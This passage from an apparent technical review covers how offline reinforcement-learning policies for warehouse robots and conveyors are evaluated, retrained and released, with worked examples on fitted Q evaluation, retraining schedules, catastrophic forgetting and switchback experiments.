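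1. Collect logged transitions, each with a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$.
2. Start with a value estimate $Q_0$ of zero everywhere.
3. For each transition, look up what the new policy $\pi$ would do in $s'$ and calculate the target $y = r + \gamma Q_k(s', \pi(s'))$.
4. Fit a new estimate $Q_{k+1}$ that predicts these targets from $s$ and $a$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.
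6. Average $Q(s, \pi(s))$ over a set of starting situations.

To score the existing controller in the same way, engineers replace $\pi(s')$ with the action that the log contains.

Suppose a conveyor is either calm or jammed. When it is calm, fast release earns a reward of 10 and causes a jam, while slow release earns 8 and keeps it calm. When it is jammed, slow release earns 2 and clears the jam. Policy B always releases slowly. With a discount factor of 0.6, its estimated value in the calm state is 8 after one round of evaluation, 12.8 after two and 15.68 after three, and it settles at 20. Policy A releases fast when the conveyor is calm and slowly when it is jammed, and its value in the calm state settles at 17.5. From the calm state, B's long-run value is therefore 14% higher than A's, even though its immediate reward is 20% lower.

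The method uses the new policy's own choice in step 3 instead of a maximum, which removes one cause of overestimation. But its values for choices that the logs don't contain are still guesses. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with simulated robot arms. The estimates were off by 2% to 6% when the logs covered the policy's actions well, and the errors were five to ten times as large when the logs contained only successful human demonstrations. A policy that moved at random and never succeeded still got positive estimates, some higher than those of trained policies.

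Engineers should also check how closely a policy's choices match the logged ones. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a medical study, kept the 10% of each algorithm's candidate policies that were closest to the recorded decisions, then picked the one with the highest estimated value. This rules out policies that score well only because the logs contain no data on the actions they choose.

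### Amazon's package-release study

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* is the most detailed published example of this approach in a warehouse. In the SLAM (scan, label, apply and manifest) step, machines label packages and send them to the conveyors. If packages leave faster than the conveyors can take them, protective controls slow or stop the belts. The existing controller prevents this by throttling, or lengthening the pause between packages, but too much throttling creates a backlog upstream.

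The policy makes one decision every 15 minutes. It observes recent throughput and congestion, along with earlier picking and packing activity, which helps it anticipate how many packages will arrive. Each machine has several throttling levels, and ten machines with five levels each would have nearly ten million combinations. The policy therefore sets each machine's average throttling over the interval, which reduces the action to one number per machine. The reward combines downstream congestion with the share of packed packages still waiting for a label.

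The researchers used 65,088 samples for training and 21,510 later ones for testing. Neighbouring samples share some of the same history, so a random split would have leaked test data into training. They trained three algorithms with five random seeds each. Besides CQL, these were BCQ, which only considers actions similar to the logged ones, and TD3+BC, which rewards the policy for imitating the log. All the figures below are estimates from logs, and the percentages are relative to the existing controller:

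| Policy | Fitted Q evaluation | Estimated immediate reward | Throttling duration | Score in learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | +22.97% | −114.20% | −3.18% | 1.00 |
| BCQ | +10.49% | +0.64% | −7.65% | 0.64 |
| TD3+BC | +9.90% | −2.93% | −0.57% | 0.00 |
| Existing controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The 22.97% is a change in estimated reward, although the researchers describe it as an improvement in "system health". The percentage depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. In the conveyor example, B's value of 20 is 14% higher than A's 17.5. Adding 10 to every reward would raise both values by 25 and cut the gain to 6%, although neither policy would behave differently. The 22.97% therefore can't be converted into packages per hour.

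CQL's estimated immediate reward is the most worrying result. The researchers explain that the policies aim for long-term performance and so sometimes sacrifice immediate reward. The conveyor example shows that this can happen, but a loss of 114% is hard to explain this way. If the existing controller earns 1 per interval and the discount factor is 0.6, its total is 2.5. For CQL's total to be 22.97% higher after a first reward of −0.14, the later intervals would have to contribute about 3.2 instead of 1.5. The immediate reward is also measured over a window after the decision, so it already includes some of the delayed benefit.

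Another possible explanation is that CQL picks throttling settings that are rare in the logs, where the model that predicts immediate rewards is unreliable. This fits the results for individual seeds, where CQL's change in immediate reward ranged from −226% to +17% while its gain in fitted Q evaluation stayed between 19% and 27%. The five trained versions probably behave quite differently, even though their main scores are similar.

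CQL's average reduction in throttling also depends heavily on one seed. CQL cut throttling by 9.14% with that seed and by 1.49% to 1.78% with the other four. Without that seed, the average reduction is 1.69% instead of 3.18%. BCQ reduced throttling by 7.30% to 8.05% with every seed and had a slightly positive immediate reward, so it may be the safer candidate despite its lower long-term score.

As a second check, the researchers trained a Deep Koopman network to predict how the conveyor system changes, and ran each policy in it for eight decisions, or two hours. The network's predictions over that period had a weighted error of 22.25%. CQL ranked first and BCQ second, as in fitted Q evaluation. But TD3+BC did worse than the existing controller, although fitted Q evaluation had estimated that it would do 9.90% better.

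The scores from the learned model also don't show how much the policies differ, because the researchers set the worst policy's score to 0 and the best policy's to 1. Returns of 100, 100.27, 100.64 and 101 would produce the scores in the table. Since both methods learned from the same warehouse's logs, they may share mistakes.

CQL's gain by fitted Q evaluation fell from 6.21% at low volume to 5.90% at medium volume and 1.89% at high volume. The policy sensibly throttled more at high volume, but the researchers report that congestion is most frequent then, so that is when an improvement would matter most. All three gains are far below the overall gain of 22.97%. An overall gain would normally fall between the smallest and largest gains of its parts, and the researchers do not explain why this one does not.

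The researchers never ran any of these policies in the warehouse. The results make CQL and BCQ worth testing further but are too inconsistent to justify replacing the existing controller.

### How logs mislead after drift

Records from before a permanent change can bias a new policy. Suppose a trip took 60 seconds before the site closed an aisle and takes 90 seconds now. If three-quarters of the records come from before the change, training on all of them will give an estimate of 67.5 seconds, which is wrong for both layouts. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error of such value estimates, and this limit rises with the size of the shift. If the log includes layout versions, engineers can remove outdated records or give them less weight. If too few new records remain, it is better to correct the simulator,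 because engineers can close the aisle there in minutes.

Overrides can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the policy proposes fast release 100 times while the conveyor is crowded, and the supervisor blocks it 90 times. The supervisor allows the other ten after seeing that the dock is about to clear, and they go well. An algorithm trained on these records learns that fast release works on a crowded conveyor. If the new policy runs without that supervisor, it will cause the jams that the supervisor used to prevent. It helps to record the reason for each override and to add what the supervisor saw, such as the state of the dock, to the policy's inputs.

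Deadlocks are so rare that they hardly affect an average score. At a site with 1,000 robots and four deadlocks a day, each wasting 22 robot-minutes, the total loss is 88 of the 1.44 million robot-minutes in a day, or 0.006%. A policy that doubled the number of deadlocks would get almost the same score in fitted Q evaluation. Peaks are more common but can be missing from a test period. Test data from February to October, for example, do not cover Christmas. Engineers should therefore report results for peak hours separately and estimate the number of deadlocks directly.

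Copying the few recorded deadlocks many times into the training data makes the algorithm overestimate how likely deadlocks are. It is better to start many simulated runs from situations that came just before a real deadlock. The policy then gets more practice at avoiding deadlocks, while the simulator still determines how often each choice leads to one.

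## When to retrain and how to update the policy

An operator can retrain a policy at fixed intervals, retrain it when monitoring raises an alarm, or let it keep learning during live operation. Most research on this choice concerns prediction models, such as fraud detectors, so its results apply only partly to warehouse controllers.

### A schedule from two numbers

Suppose retraining costs $C$ euros, including testing and release. A new policy starts with no avoidable loss, and the weekly loss then grows by $d$ euros each week, so after $t$ weeks the site is losing $dt$ euros a week. If the operator retrains every $T$ weeks, the loss over one interval adds up to $dT^2/2$. Adding the retraining cost and dividing by $T$ gives the average weekly cost:

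$$K(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

This is lowest where its derivative, $-C/T^2 + d/2$, equals zero:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

With $C$ = 20,000 euros and $d$ = 1,600 euros, the best interval is the square root of 25, or five weeks. The site then spends 4,000 euros a week on retraining and loses another 4,000 a week on average to drift. (At a site that completes 1,200 orders an hour around the clock, a decline of 0.5% a week means about 1,000 more lost orders each week, so this $d$ values an order at about 1.60 euros.)

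The exact interval matters little. Retraining every four weeks would cost a total of 8,200 euros a week, compared with the minimum of 8,000, and retraining every ten weeks would cost 10,000. An operator who underestimated $d$ by a factor of four would choose ten weeks and pay only 25% too much. A rough estimate of $d$ is therefore good enough, and engineers can get one by keeping old policies and running them in the simulator on this week's orders.

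The rule assumes that the loss grows steadily, that retraining removes all of it and that the new policy takes over at once. Delay adds to the cost without changing the best interval. If testing takes a week, each policy is a week out of date when it goes live, which adds 1,600 euros to every week's loss whatever the schedule. Sudden changes are a bigger problem. If a closed aisle costs 8,000 euros a week from the first day and retraining would fix it, retraining pays for itself in two and a half weeks, and there is no reason to wait for the next scheduled date.

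At the best interval, the accumulated loss $dT^2/2$ equals $C$. An operator who can measure the loss can therefore retrain when it reaches 20,000 euros since the last release, without estimating $d$. Under steady drift this also gives five weeks, and the interval shortens if the drift speeds up and lengthens if it slows down.

### Retraining on an alarm

Retraining only when something has changed sounds more efficient than following a calendar. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested this in 3,933 runs with simple classifiers, on artificial data and on records of network attacks and loan defaults. Each run allowed a limited number of retrainings (5, 10 or 20), and drift began halfway through. The table shows accuracy after that point on the artificial data, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

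| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical change detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining outperformed the alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. It did worse under recurring drift, but the difference was not statistically significant. The alarms did worse mostly because they triggered retraining too readily or too rarely. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the drift began, in response to random variation. The change detector retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift.

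*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) found the reverse in a simulation with a simple statistical model. Katz keeps a shadow copy of the model, which learns from all new data but makes no live predictions. The distance between the shadow and live models triggers retraining. This distance is adjusted for the time since the last retraining, because the two models drift apart a little even when nothing has changed. The trigger had a lower total cost than the best fixed schedule in all 72 drift scenarios, by about a third on average, but its total cost was only 2.5% lower than that of a well-tuned CUSUM. When nothing changed, the trigger led to 1.4 retrainings on average, compared with 47 for the schedule.

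The two studies' results probably conflict because the studies penalised false alarms differently. Katz tuned every trigger to minimise the combined cost of retraining and poor predictions, so a false alarm added only the cost of one retraining. Dasari's tests allowed only a few retrainings, so a false alarm used one up and could leave none for the real drift. A warehouse seldom has such a strict limit, and its staff can look for the cause of an alarm before anyone retrains. Dasari's result is best read as a reason not to let an alarm start retraining automatically.

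Katz also tests a rule that looks only one period ahead and retrains when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of retraining. In the warehouse example, the weekly loss would take 12.5 weeks to reach the retraining cost of 20,000 euros, and the average cost would be 11,600 euros a week instead of 8,000. The rule waits too long because it ignores the benefit of a new policy in later weeks. Katz acknowledges that a full treatment could move the threshold. In the simulation, the triggers based on this rule cost about 15% more than the tuned CUSUM.

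*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that records how earlier models performed on later data and forecasts how the current model and its possible successors will perform. It then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using a cautious estimate of each that the true cost should stay below 95% of the time. The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, when retraining was expensive, it retrained 0.1 times on average, whereas a standard change detector retrained once and had a 22% higher total cost.

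They also prove that at most $n - \sqrt{C/L}$ retrainings can be worthwhile over $n$ weeks, where $L$ is the largest difference in weekly loss between two policies trained a week apart. With $L$ = 1,600 euros, the limit for four weeks is 0.46, so an operator who has an up-to-date policy and plans to rebuild the floor in four weeks should wait until then to retrain. For a full year the limit is 48, which is too loose to help.

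A warehouse could sensibly retrain on a schedule and let alarms bring the next retraining forward once staff have diagnosed the cause. Dasari leaves tests of such combinations to future work. The schedule also has to leave enough time for each retraining to finish. Dasari's simulator could run only one retraining at a time, so when each took 520 steps on a 500-step schedule, every other one was skipped. Likewise, a warehouse that schedules retraining every five weeks but needs six weeks to train, test and release a policy would get a new one every ten weeks.

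Besides retraining, operators can alert staff or return to an earlier model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) treats these as separate actions with their own costs. Returning to an earlier model makes most sense when performance began to decline on the day of a release.

### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues object to the whole cycle of freezing, declining and retraining. They argue that a policy should keep learning after deployment if the world is too complex for it ever to become optimal and a trustworthy reward is still available. They suggest that operators ask three questions:

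1. Does the system keep receiving a signal of how well it is doing?
2. Does performance fall without intervention?
3. Is periodic retraining costly, slow or insufficient?

They write that freezing the policy gives up performance if all three answers are yes. In the example above, continual learning could save at most the full 8,000 euros a week, half of it in retraining costs and half in losses between retrainings.

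In their own experiment, the rusting pendulum described earlier, a learner that kept updating coped with rising friction better than its frozen copies did. But the researchers never retrained those copies, so the experiment does not show that continual learning beats retraining on a five-week schedule.

Dasari offers some support from prediction models. When the classifiers updated themselves after every example, none of 54 comparisons between retraining triggers (with never retraining as one of the options) showed a practically important difference. Without those updates, 44 of 54 did. However, these were linear models that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and a wrong prediction had no effect on the next example.

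### Lyft's online learning

The strongest live example comes from Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds, an optimiser matches waiting riders to drivers. It favours trips with a high fare and a destination where the driver will be valuable. After each trip, the system updates its estimate for the place where the trip began:

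$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma^{\tau} V(s') - V(s) \right)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $\tau$ the length of the trip, $s'$ the destination and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose a driver's estimated value is 100 dollars at the starting place and 110 at the destination, and the fare is 20. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth 130 dollars, 30 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the starting place rises to 103. If a driver stays idle, the estimate falls slightly. Over New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above those of the previous week. They returned to normal a few days later, without anyone retraining the system.

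Lyft tested the system for a month in 2021 by switching it on and off across its regions. With it on, the share of requests that Lyft could not match with a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and adopted the system everywhere.

These results are impressive for a live logistics system. Behdin and colleagues credit the improvement to online adaptation, but their experiment cannot separate the benefit of adapting online from the benefit of planning ahead. They compared their method with Lyft's previous matching method, which did not account for where drivers would end up. A frozen policy that had learned typical driver values for each place and hour might have achieved much of the same gain.

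Lyft also limited what its system could learn. The system changes only its estimates of driver value, and a conventional optimiser still makes the matches. Azagirre and colleagues write that it is "hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself." They rejected deep neural networks for the estimates because they did not consider them transparent enough for such a critical component. Even so, an early version overlooked some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

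### The argument for frozen policies

Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly, list its weaknesses and know that the warehouse is running the version they tested. Behdin and colleagues argue that this safety does not last, because a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback controller for a system that keeps learning.

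The case for continual updates is weaker in warehouses than in some other settings. A decline of 0.5% a week gives staff time to respond, whereas a bad update can jam a floor within minutes. Continual updates also make a decline harder to diagnose, because when the policy changes every hour, a recent update is always a possible cause.

Another objection is that scheduled retraining is already a form of adaptation. Behdin and colleagues partly accept this. They count retraining as continual learning if the system itself decides when and how to do it, but object that human experts usually make those decisions, which limits the system to what the experts know. Automatically triggered retraining in a simulator would address much of their concern, and engineers could still test every new version before release.

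They also concede that their argument doesn't apply where rewards are missing or unreliable. They suggest that if rewards are only late, a learner can use changes in the estimated value of its situation until the rewards arrive.

### Whether a warehouse qualifies

A warehouse has plenty of performance data, but the results of some decisions, such as where to store a tote, arrive late and mixed with the effects of many other decisions. Behdin and colleagues suggest using estimated values instead, but these may also be out of date after demand changes.

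The simulations of changed demand described earlier suggest that performance will probably decline somewhat without intervention, but nobody has published measurements from a live warehouse showing how fast this happens. The answer to the third question depends on the simulator. If it is accurate and a training run takes a night, periodic retraining is neither slow nor especially expensive.

The time lost to exploration may decide whether continual learning is better than scheduled retraining. A policy learns about an alternative only by trying it, and on a live floor each failed attempt delays real orders. Suppose a controller makes 360,000 decisions an hour for 1,000 robots and chooses 1% of them at random. If each random choice wastes half a robot-minute, the fleet loses 1,800 robot-minutes an hour, or 3% of its time. On the five-week schedule, the policy is on average two and a half weeks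 old, so a decline of 0.5% a week reduces throughput by 1.25%, and retraining adds a loss of about the same size. Continual learning would then lose more than it saved. With faster drift or less wasteful exploration, it could be the better choice.

A ride-hailing company can try a new method in one city and leave the others alone, but a poor choice at a warehouse's main crossing affects the whole building. Live learning therefore looks most suitable for small adjustments with quick feedback and strict limits, such as changes to estimated travel times or a few planner settings.

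### Tuning settings instead of a policy

Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, develop this kind of limited adjustment at Amazon. They study warehouses that store goods on mobile shelves packed into dense blocks. To reach a shelf in the middle of a block, robots must first move others out of the way. They can shuffle these within the block, which is slow, or carry them to another block, which adds traffic to the lanes. A conventional planner picks the plan with the lowest cost:

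$$F = c_1 n_{\text{slide}} + c_2 n_{\text{lift}} + c_3 n_{\text{dig}}$$

The three counts are the numbers of short moves, lifts and removals to other blocks. A high $c_3$ makes the planner shuffle shelves within the block rather than send them to other blocks. The researchers tuned $c_3$ and the limit on how much work can queue at each picking station.

Their method, extremum seeking, makes a setting rise and fall slightly in a slow wave and checks whether throughput follows. In simplified form,

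$$\theta_k = \hat{\theta}_k + a \sin(\omega t_k), \qquad \hat{\theta}_{k+1} = \hat{\theta}_k + \kappa \, \overline{\tilde{y}_k \sin(\omega (t_k - \tau))}$$

where $\hat{\theta}_k$ is the current best guess, $\theta_k$ is the setting actually in use, $a$ is the size of the wave, and $\tilde{y}_k$ is throughput after removing slow trends. The bar denotes a moving average, and $\kappa$ sets the size of each correction. The delay $\tau$ allows for the time that a change takes to affect throughput.

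Suppose the queue limit swings between 1.8 and 2.2. If throughput reaches 1,212 when the limit is high and 1,188 when it is low, the averaged product is 6, so the software raises its guess. If throughput moves the opposite way, the product is −6 and the software lowers its guess. Near the best setting, the product is close to zero and the guess stays about the same.

In the simulator, a change in the removal cost took about four minutes to affect throughput, so the researchers updated the settings every five minutes. A full wave took about 52 minutes in the first tests. When they tuned both settings together, they used waves of about 37 and 150 minutes so that the software could separate the effects.

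All the results come from a simulator. The researchers took settings that worked well for 300 robots on one map and tested them with 200 or 400 robots, or with larger storage blocks. Extremum seeking, starting from those settings, raised throughput by an average of 5.0% compared with leaving them fixed (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 7.4%). Results for individual runs ranged from a 3.0% loss to a 17.3% gain. When both the map and the fleet size changed, the average gain was 4.0%, but the confidence interval included zero.

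To test changing conditions, Tokekar and colleagues simulated 1,600 robots and closed half the picking stations partway through an eight-hour run. The gain over fixed settings was 3.5% before the closure and 14.3% after it, or 8.4% overall, averaged over five runs. The software mainly raised the average queue limit, from 3.3 to 4.3, and hardly changed the removal cost. A hand-written rule that allows longer queues when stations close might therefore achieve much of this gain, but the researchers compared their method only with fixed settings.

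The method needs far less exploration than a learned policy because it varies only two numbers within set limits. On quiet days, however, throughput hardly responds to the settings, so the software would be following random variation. An operator should pause it then unless work is waiting. The method also optimises only what it measures, so if longer queues increase throughput but delay urgent orders, the limits have to be set to prevent those delays.

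### Fine-tuning or starting afresh

Once an operator decides to retrain, engineers can fine-tune the current network or train a new one. Fine-tuning is usually faster because the current network can already move totes without causing jams. But it can overwrite old skills, and a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning. A new network starts without either problem, but it learns only what is in the new training data.

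### Forgetting the December peak

If engineers fine-tune a policy each month on recent orders, it trains on ordinary days from January to November. Each update may alter the parts of the network that handled last December's peak, so when the peak returns, the policy may do worse than it did a year earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) measured catastrophic forgetting in a parking simulation. A car had to learn perpendicular parking, two kinds of diagonal parking and parallel parking, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in performance on the earlier tasks between learning them and the end of training. With PPO, backward transfer was −0.904, where −1 would mean going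 from constant success to constant failure. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking spaces, so even small changes can cause severe forgetting.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of parameter $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how important it was. This improved PPO's backward transfer only to between −0.76 and −0.82. The strongest penalty the researchers tried also reduced how much earlier training helped with new tasks.

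Replaying old data worked better. SAC, an algorithm that learns from a buffer of stored experience, kept its skill at perpendicular parking long after training moved on to other tasks. The buffer held a million steps, and the skill began to fade at about 1.25 million steps, once new experience had replaced much of the old. A warehouse buffer that keeps only the last six months would lose last December's data by July. Engineers should therefore reserve part of the buffer for each season instead of always deleting the oldest records.

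When the researchers mixed all four tasks throughout training, every algorithm did about as well on each task as when it learned that task alone. A warehouse with a simulator can do the same by saving December's orders and including those days in every retraining. Simulating saved orders also suits PPO, which needs fresh decisions from the current policy and cannot properly reuse old ones. Engineers can also run the old orders on the current layout, which is another advantage over a buffer.

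Keeping a separate policy for each season avoids forgetting altogether, since nobody updates the December policy in spring. But the warehouse layout may change before the next December, so engineers should test that policy on the current layout in early autumn, while there is time to fine-tune it before the peak.

### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. Some of its units stop responding to most inputs, and others start to behave almost identically. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study in which standard networks lost all their plasticity on continual-learning tasks within a few million updates.

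McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. Ordinary training reached strong performance early on, then collapsed, with an average score below zero at the end. Existing remedies find units that contribute little and reset them completely, but such abrupt changes can themselves destabilise training. The researchers instead move each unit's incoming weights $W$ part of the way towards fresh random values $\xi$:

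$$W \leftarrow (1 - r) W + r \xi$$

The fraction $r$ is larger for units that contribute less. With $r$ = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 moves a tenth of the way toward a fresh value of 0.2, which makes it 0.74. The weights leading out of the unit shrink by the same fraction. When a collapse was defined as a lasting fall of at least 8,000 points, this was the only method that did not collapse in any of 15 runs. With a threshold of 4,000 points, ordinary training and every method based on complete resets collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

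Another remedy is to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, and relearn from the stored data. *AltNet* notes that resetting the whole network causes a sharp fall in performance. This would be a serious problem for a policy that learns while controlling a live warehouse, but it matters much less with periodic retraining, because the old policy keeps running the warehouse until the new one has recovered and passed its tests.

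Loss of plasticity is mainly a risk for sites that use continual learning or fine-tune the same network for years. Engineers can check for it by occasionally training a new network on the same data. If the new network performs clearly better, they should stop fine-tuning the old one. Resetting parts of the network still needs testing outside simulation. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) reports that researchers have tried few continual-learning methods on physical systems.

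### After a layout change

Preparing a policy for a new layout takes more than new data. Engineers first have to update the simulator's map, including one-way aisles, station positions and the number of robots each aisle can hold, and then check the policy's inputs, as described earlier. If the building has grown, a network like that of Zheng and colleagues needs retraining. They suggest replacing it in future with one that does not depend on a particular map.

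Even policies designed for unfamiliar maps need some preparation. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) describes simulations in which policies trained on small maps ran on larger ones without retraining. On warehouse and sorting layouts, their throughput stayed within 1.3% of a leading conventional planner's. But the researchers still had to build new tables of distances to each goal for every map. If a site changed its layout and skipped this step, the policy would receive distances through aisles that no longer exist.

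Tests on the old layout don't reliably predict performance on the new one. *IndustryNav* (2025) found in simulation that success on new routes in a familiar warehouse can overstate how well a policy will navigate an unfamiliar one. Engineers should therefore test the policy on the planned layout and a few variations of it, in case the finished floor differs from the plan.

Engineers can do most of this before construction starts, so that a new policy is ready when the floor reopens. The monitoring also needs a new baseline. If the old layout completed 1,200 orders an hour and the new one can handle 1,300, a CUSUM that still uses 1,200 would miss a drop from 1,300 to 1,200. Until the site has collected enough data from normal operation, engineers can use the simulator's forecast as a temporary baseline and check it against the first weeks of live results.

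## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a retrained policy

A retrained policy that did well in training can still cause traffic jams in a real warehouse, so engineers should release it in stages. Each stage puts the policy in control of more of the warehouse and can reveal faults that did not appear in earlier stages.

### Replaying past peaks and deadlocks

The cheapest test takes place in the simulator. Engineers save a set of hard cases, such as the ten busiest days of last December, the day a main conveyor failed and every deadlock of the past year. Each deadlock case starts about five minutes before the robots got stuck. The simulator should replay the orders and breakdowns, while the new policy determines how the robots move.

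Test runs show whether a retrained policy can still handle situations it used to handle, such as the December peak. If it gets through 100 independent deadlock cases without getting stuck, its true failure rate in such cases is probably below 3%. Engineers should keep some cases out of training, because passing a case the policy was trained on is weak evidence that it can handle new ones.

The saved deadlocks all come from earlier policies, but a new policy will get into different situations and may cause deadlocks of its own. Engineers should therefore also simulate many ordinary days. Errors in the simulator also affect the results, just as gaps in the logs affect off-policy evaluation.

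### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new policy receives live inputs and proposes actions while the old policy keeps control of the robots. A few days of shadow running show whether the new policy produces actions in time, whether its inputs arrive in the right units and how often it proposes something that the rule checks would block. Engineers can also see where the two policies choose different actions. If they differ on 5% of decisions overall but on 60% in one zone, engineers need to examine that zone before release.

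Shadow running cannot reveal congestion that the new policy would itself cause. Suppose robots can reach the packing area by the main aisle or by aisle 7, which has room for six. The old policy always uses the main aisle, so aisle 7 is empty in every live observation. The new policy proposes aisle 7 for 25 robots in a row, and each proposal looks sensible because none of the earlier ones took effect. If the robots had followed them, the aisle would have been full after six. The shadow log contains no evidence of whether the new policy would then have switched to the main aisle or kept going and caused a jam.

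A shadow run samples situations from $d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s)$, their distribution under the old policy, but performance after release depends on $d^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s)$, their distribution under the new policy. Running the shadow for another month adds data only from the old policy's distribution. Engineers can copy live situations into the simulator and let the new policy act there for a few minutes, but then they are relying on the simulator again.

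### One zone or one shift

The first live trial should limit the damage a bad policy can do. A quiet night shift is a good start, followed by a single zone in the daytime. Such a trial can expose problems that a simulator may leave out, such as late status messages or robots that brake earlier than expected.

When a new policy is tested in one zone, that zone's figures can be misleading, because the policy may improve them by holding robots outside. The robots then queue in neighbouring zones, which the old policy still controls, so the operator has to monitor those zones too. A trial in one small zone also can't show what happens when every zone follows the new policy at once.

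One shift is too short to show a small gain in throughput. If throughput varies by 5% from shift to shift (one standard deviation), the difference between two single shifts has a standard deviation of about 7%, so chance will often produce a gap of 10% in either direction. Short trials can catch serious failures, but the operator needs a longer test to measure an improvement.

### Why splitting the robots gives a biased comparison

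A longer test that compares the two policies on the same floor, with half the robots assigned to each, works badly because the robots share aisles and stations.

Suppose a site has 100 robots that each complete 12 transports an hour. The new policy plans routes for 50 of them and sends them into gaps that the old policy would leave open. These robots complete 13 transports an hour, while the other 50 have to wait for them and complete 11. Comparing the two groups shows an 18% advantage for the new policy, but the site still completes 1,200 transports an hour. Once all 100 robots follow the new policy, the advantage disappears because there are no old-policy robots left to push past.

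The bias can also hide a real improvement. If the new policy keeps its robots out of the main aisle, all the robots move faster. Both halves might rise to 13 an hour, and the comparison would show no benefit even though the new policy had raised throughput by 8%.

Statisticians call this interference. A switchback experiment avoids it by alternating the whole site between the two policies from one block of time to the next, so that robots under different policies never compete for the same aisle. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) notes that much recent research on these experiments aims to reduce bias from interference. Behdin and colleagues note that Lyft's on-and-off test of its matching system, mentioned earlier, was a switchback.

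### How long a switchback takes

The number of blocks that each policy needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{2 \, (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between blocks under the same policy. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a 2% change in throughput when blocks vary by 5%,

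$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{2^2} \approx 98$$

The two policies together need 196 blocks, which takes about 65 days at three eight-hour blocks a day. Other cases differ widely:

| Difference to detect | Variation between blocks | Blocks per policy | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16 | 11 |
| 2% | 5% | 98 | 65 |
| 2% | 3% | 35 | 24 |
| 1% | 5% | 392 | 262 |

Reducing the variation is the best way to shorten the test. Adjusting each block for the number and kind of orders that arrived might cut the variation from 5% to 3%, which would save about 40 days.

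A company with ten similar warehouses could also run the test at all of them and finish in about a week. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a design in which several units switch back and forth, and software uses the results so far to keep the two groups comparable. Its main analysis assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another. Separate buildings fit this assumption better than zones of one building, unless the company moves orders between sites during the test. The evidence comes from simulations, none of which modeled a warehouse.

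Long tests are a problem for regular retraining. On the five-week schedule worked out earlier, retraining recovers a loss of about 2.5%. With 5% variation, detecting a gain of that size takes six weeks, so the next policy would be due before the test had finished.

For routine updates, a site can instead test whether the new policy is at most 3% worse than the old one. If the policies perform equally and blocks vary by 3%, this takes about 13 blocks per policy, or nine days (one-sided, at 5% significance and 80% power). However, a policy that is actually 2% worse still passes about one time in five. These losses can add up over many releases, so engineers should also compare every new policy with the fixed reference controller in simulation.

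### Carry-over between blocks

When the site switches policies, the new block starts with the backlog and robot positions left by the previous block, and this carry-over can hide a bad policy.

Suppose 1,150 orders arrive an hour. The old policy can complete 1,200 an hour, but the new one can complete only 1,100. After an eight-hour block under the new policy, the backlog is 400 orders. The old policy then takes over and reduces the backlog by 50 orders an hour, so it needs its whole eight-hour block to catch up. Orders wait an average of about ten minutes longer in both blocks, so a comparison of lead times shows almost no difference between the policies, even though the new one caused the entire delay.

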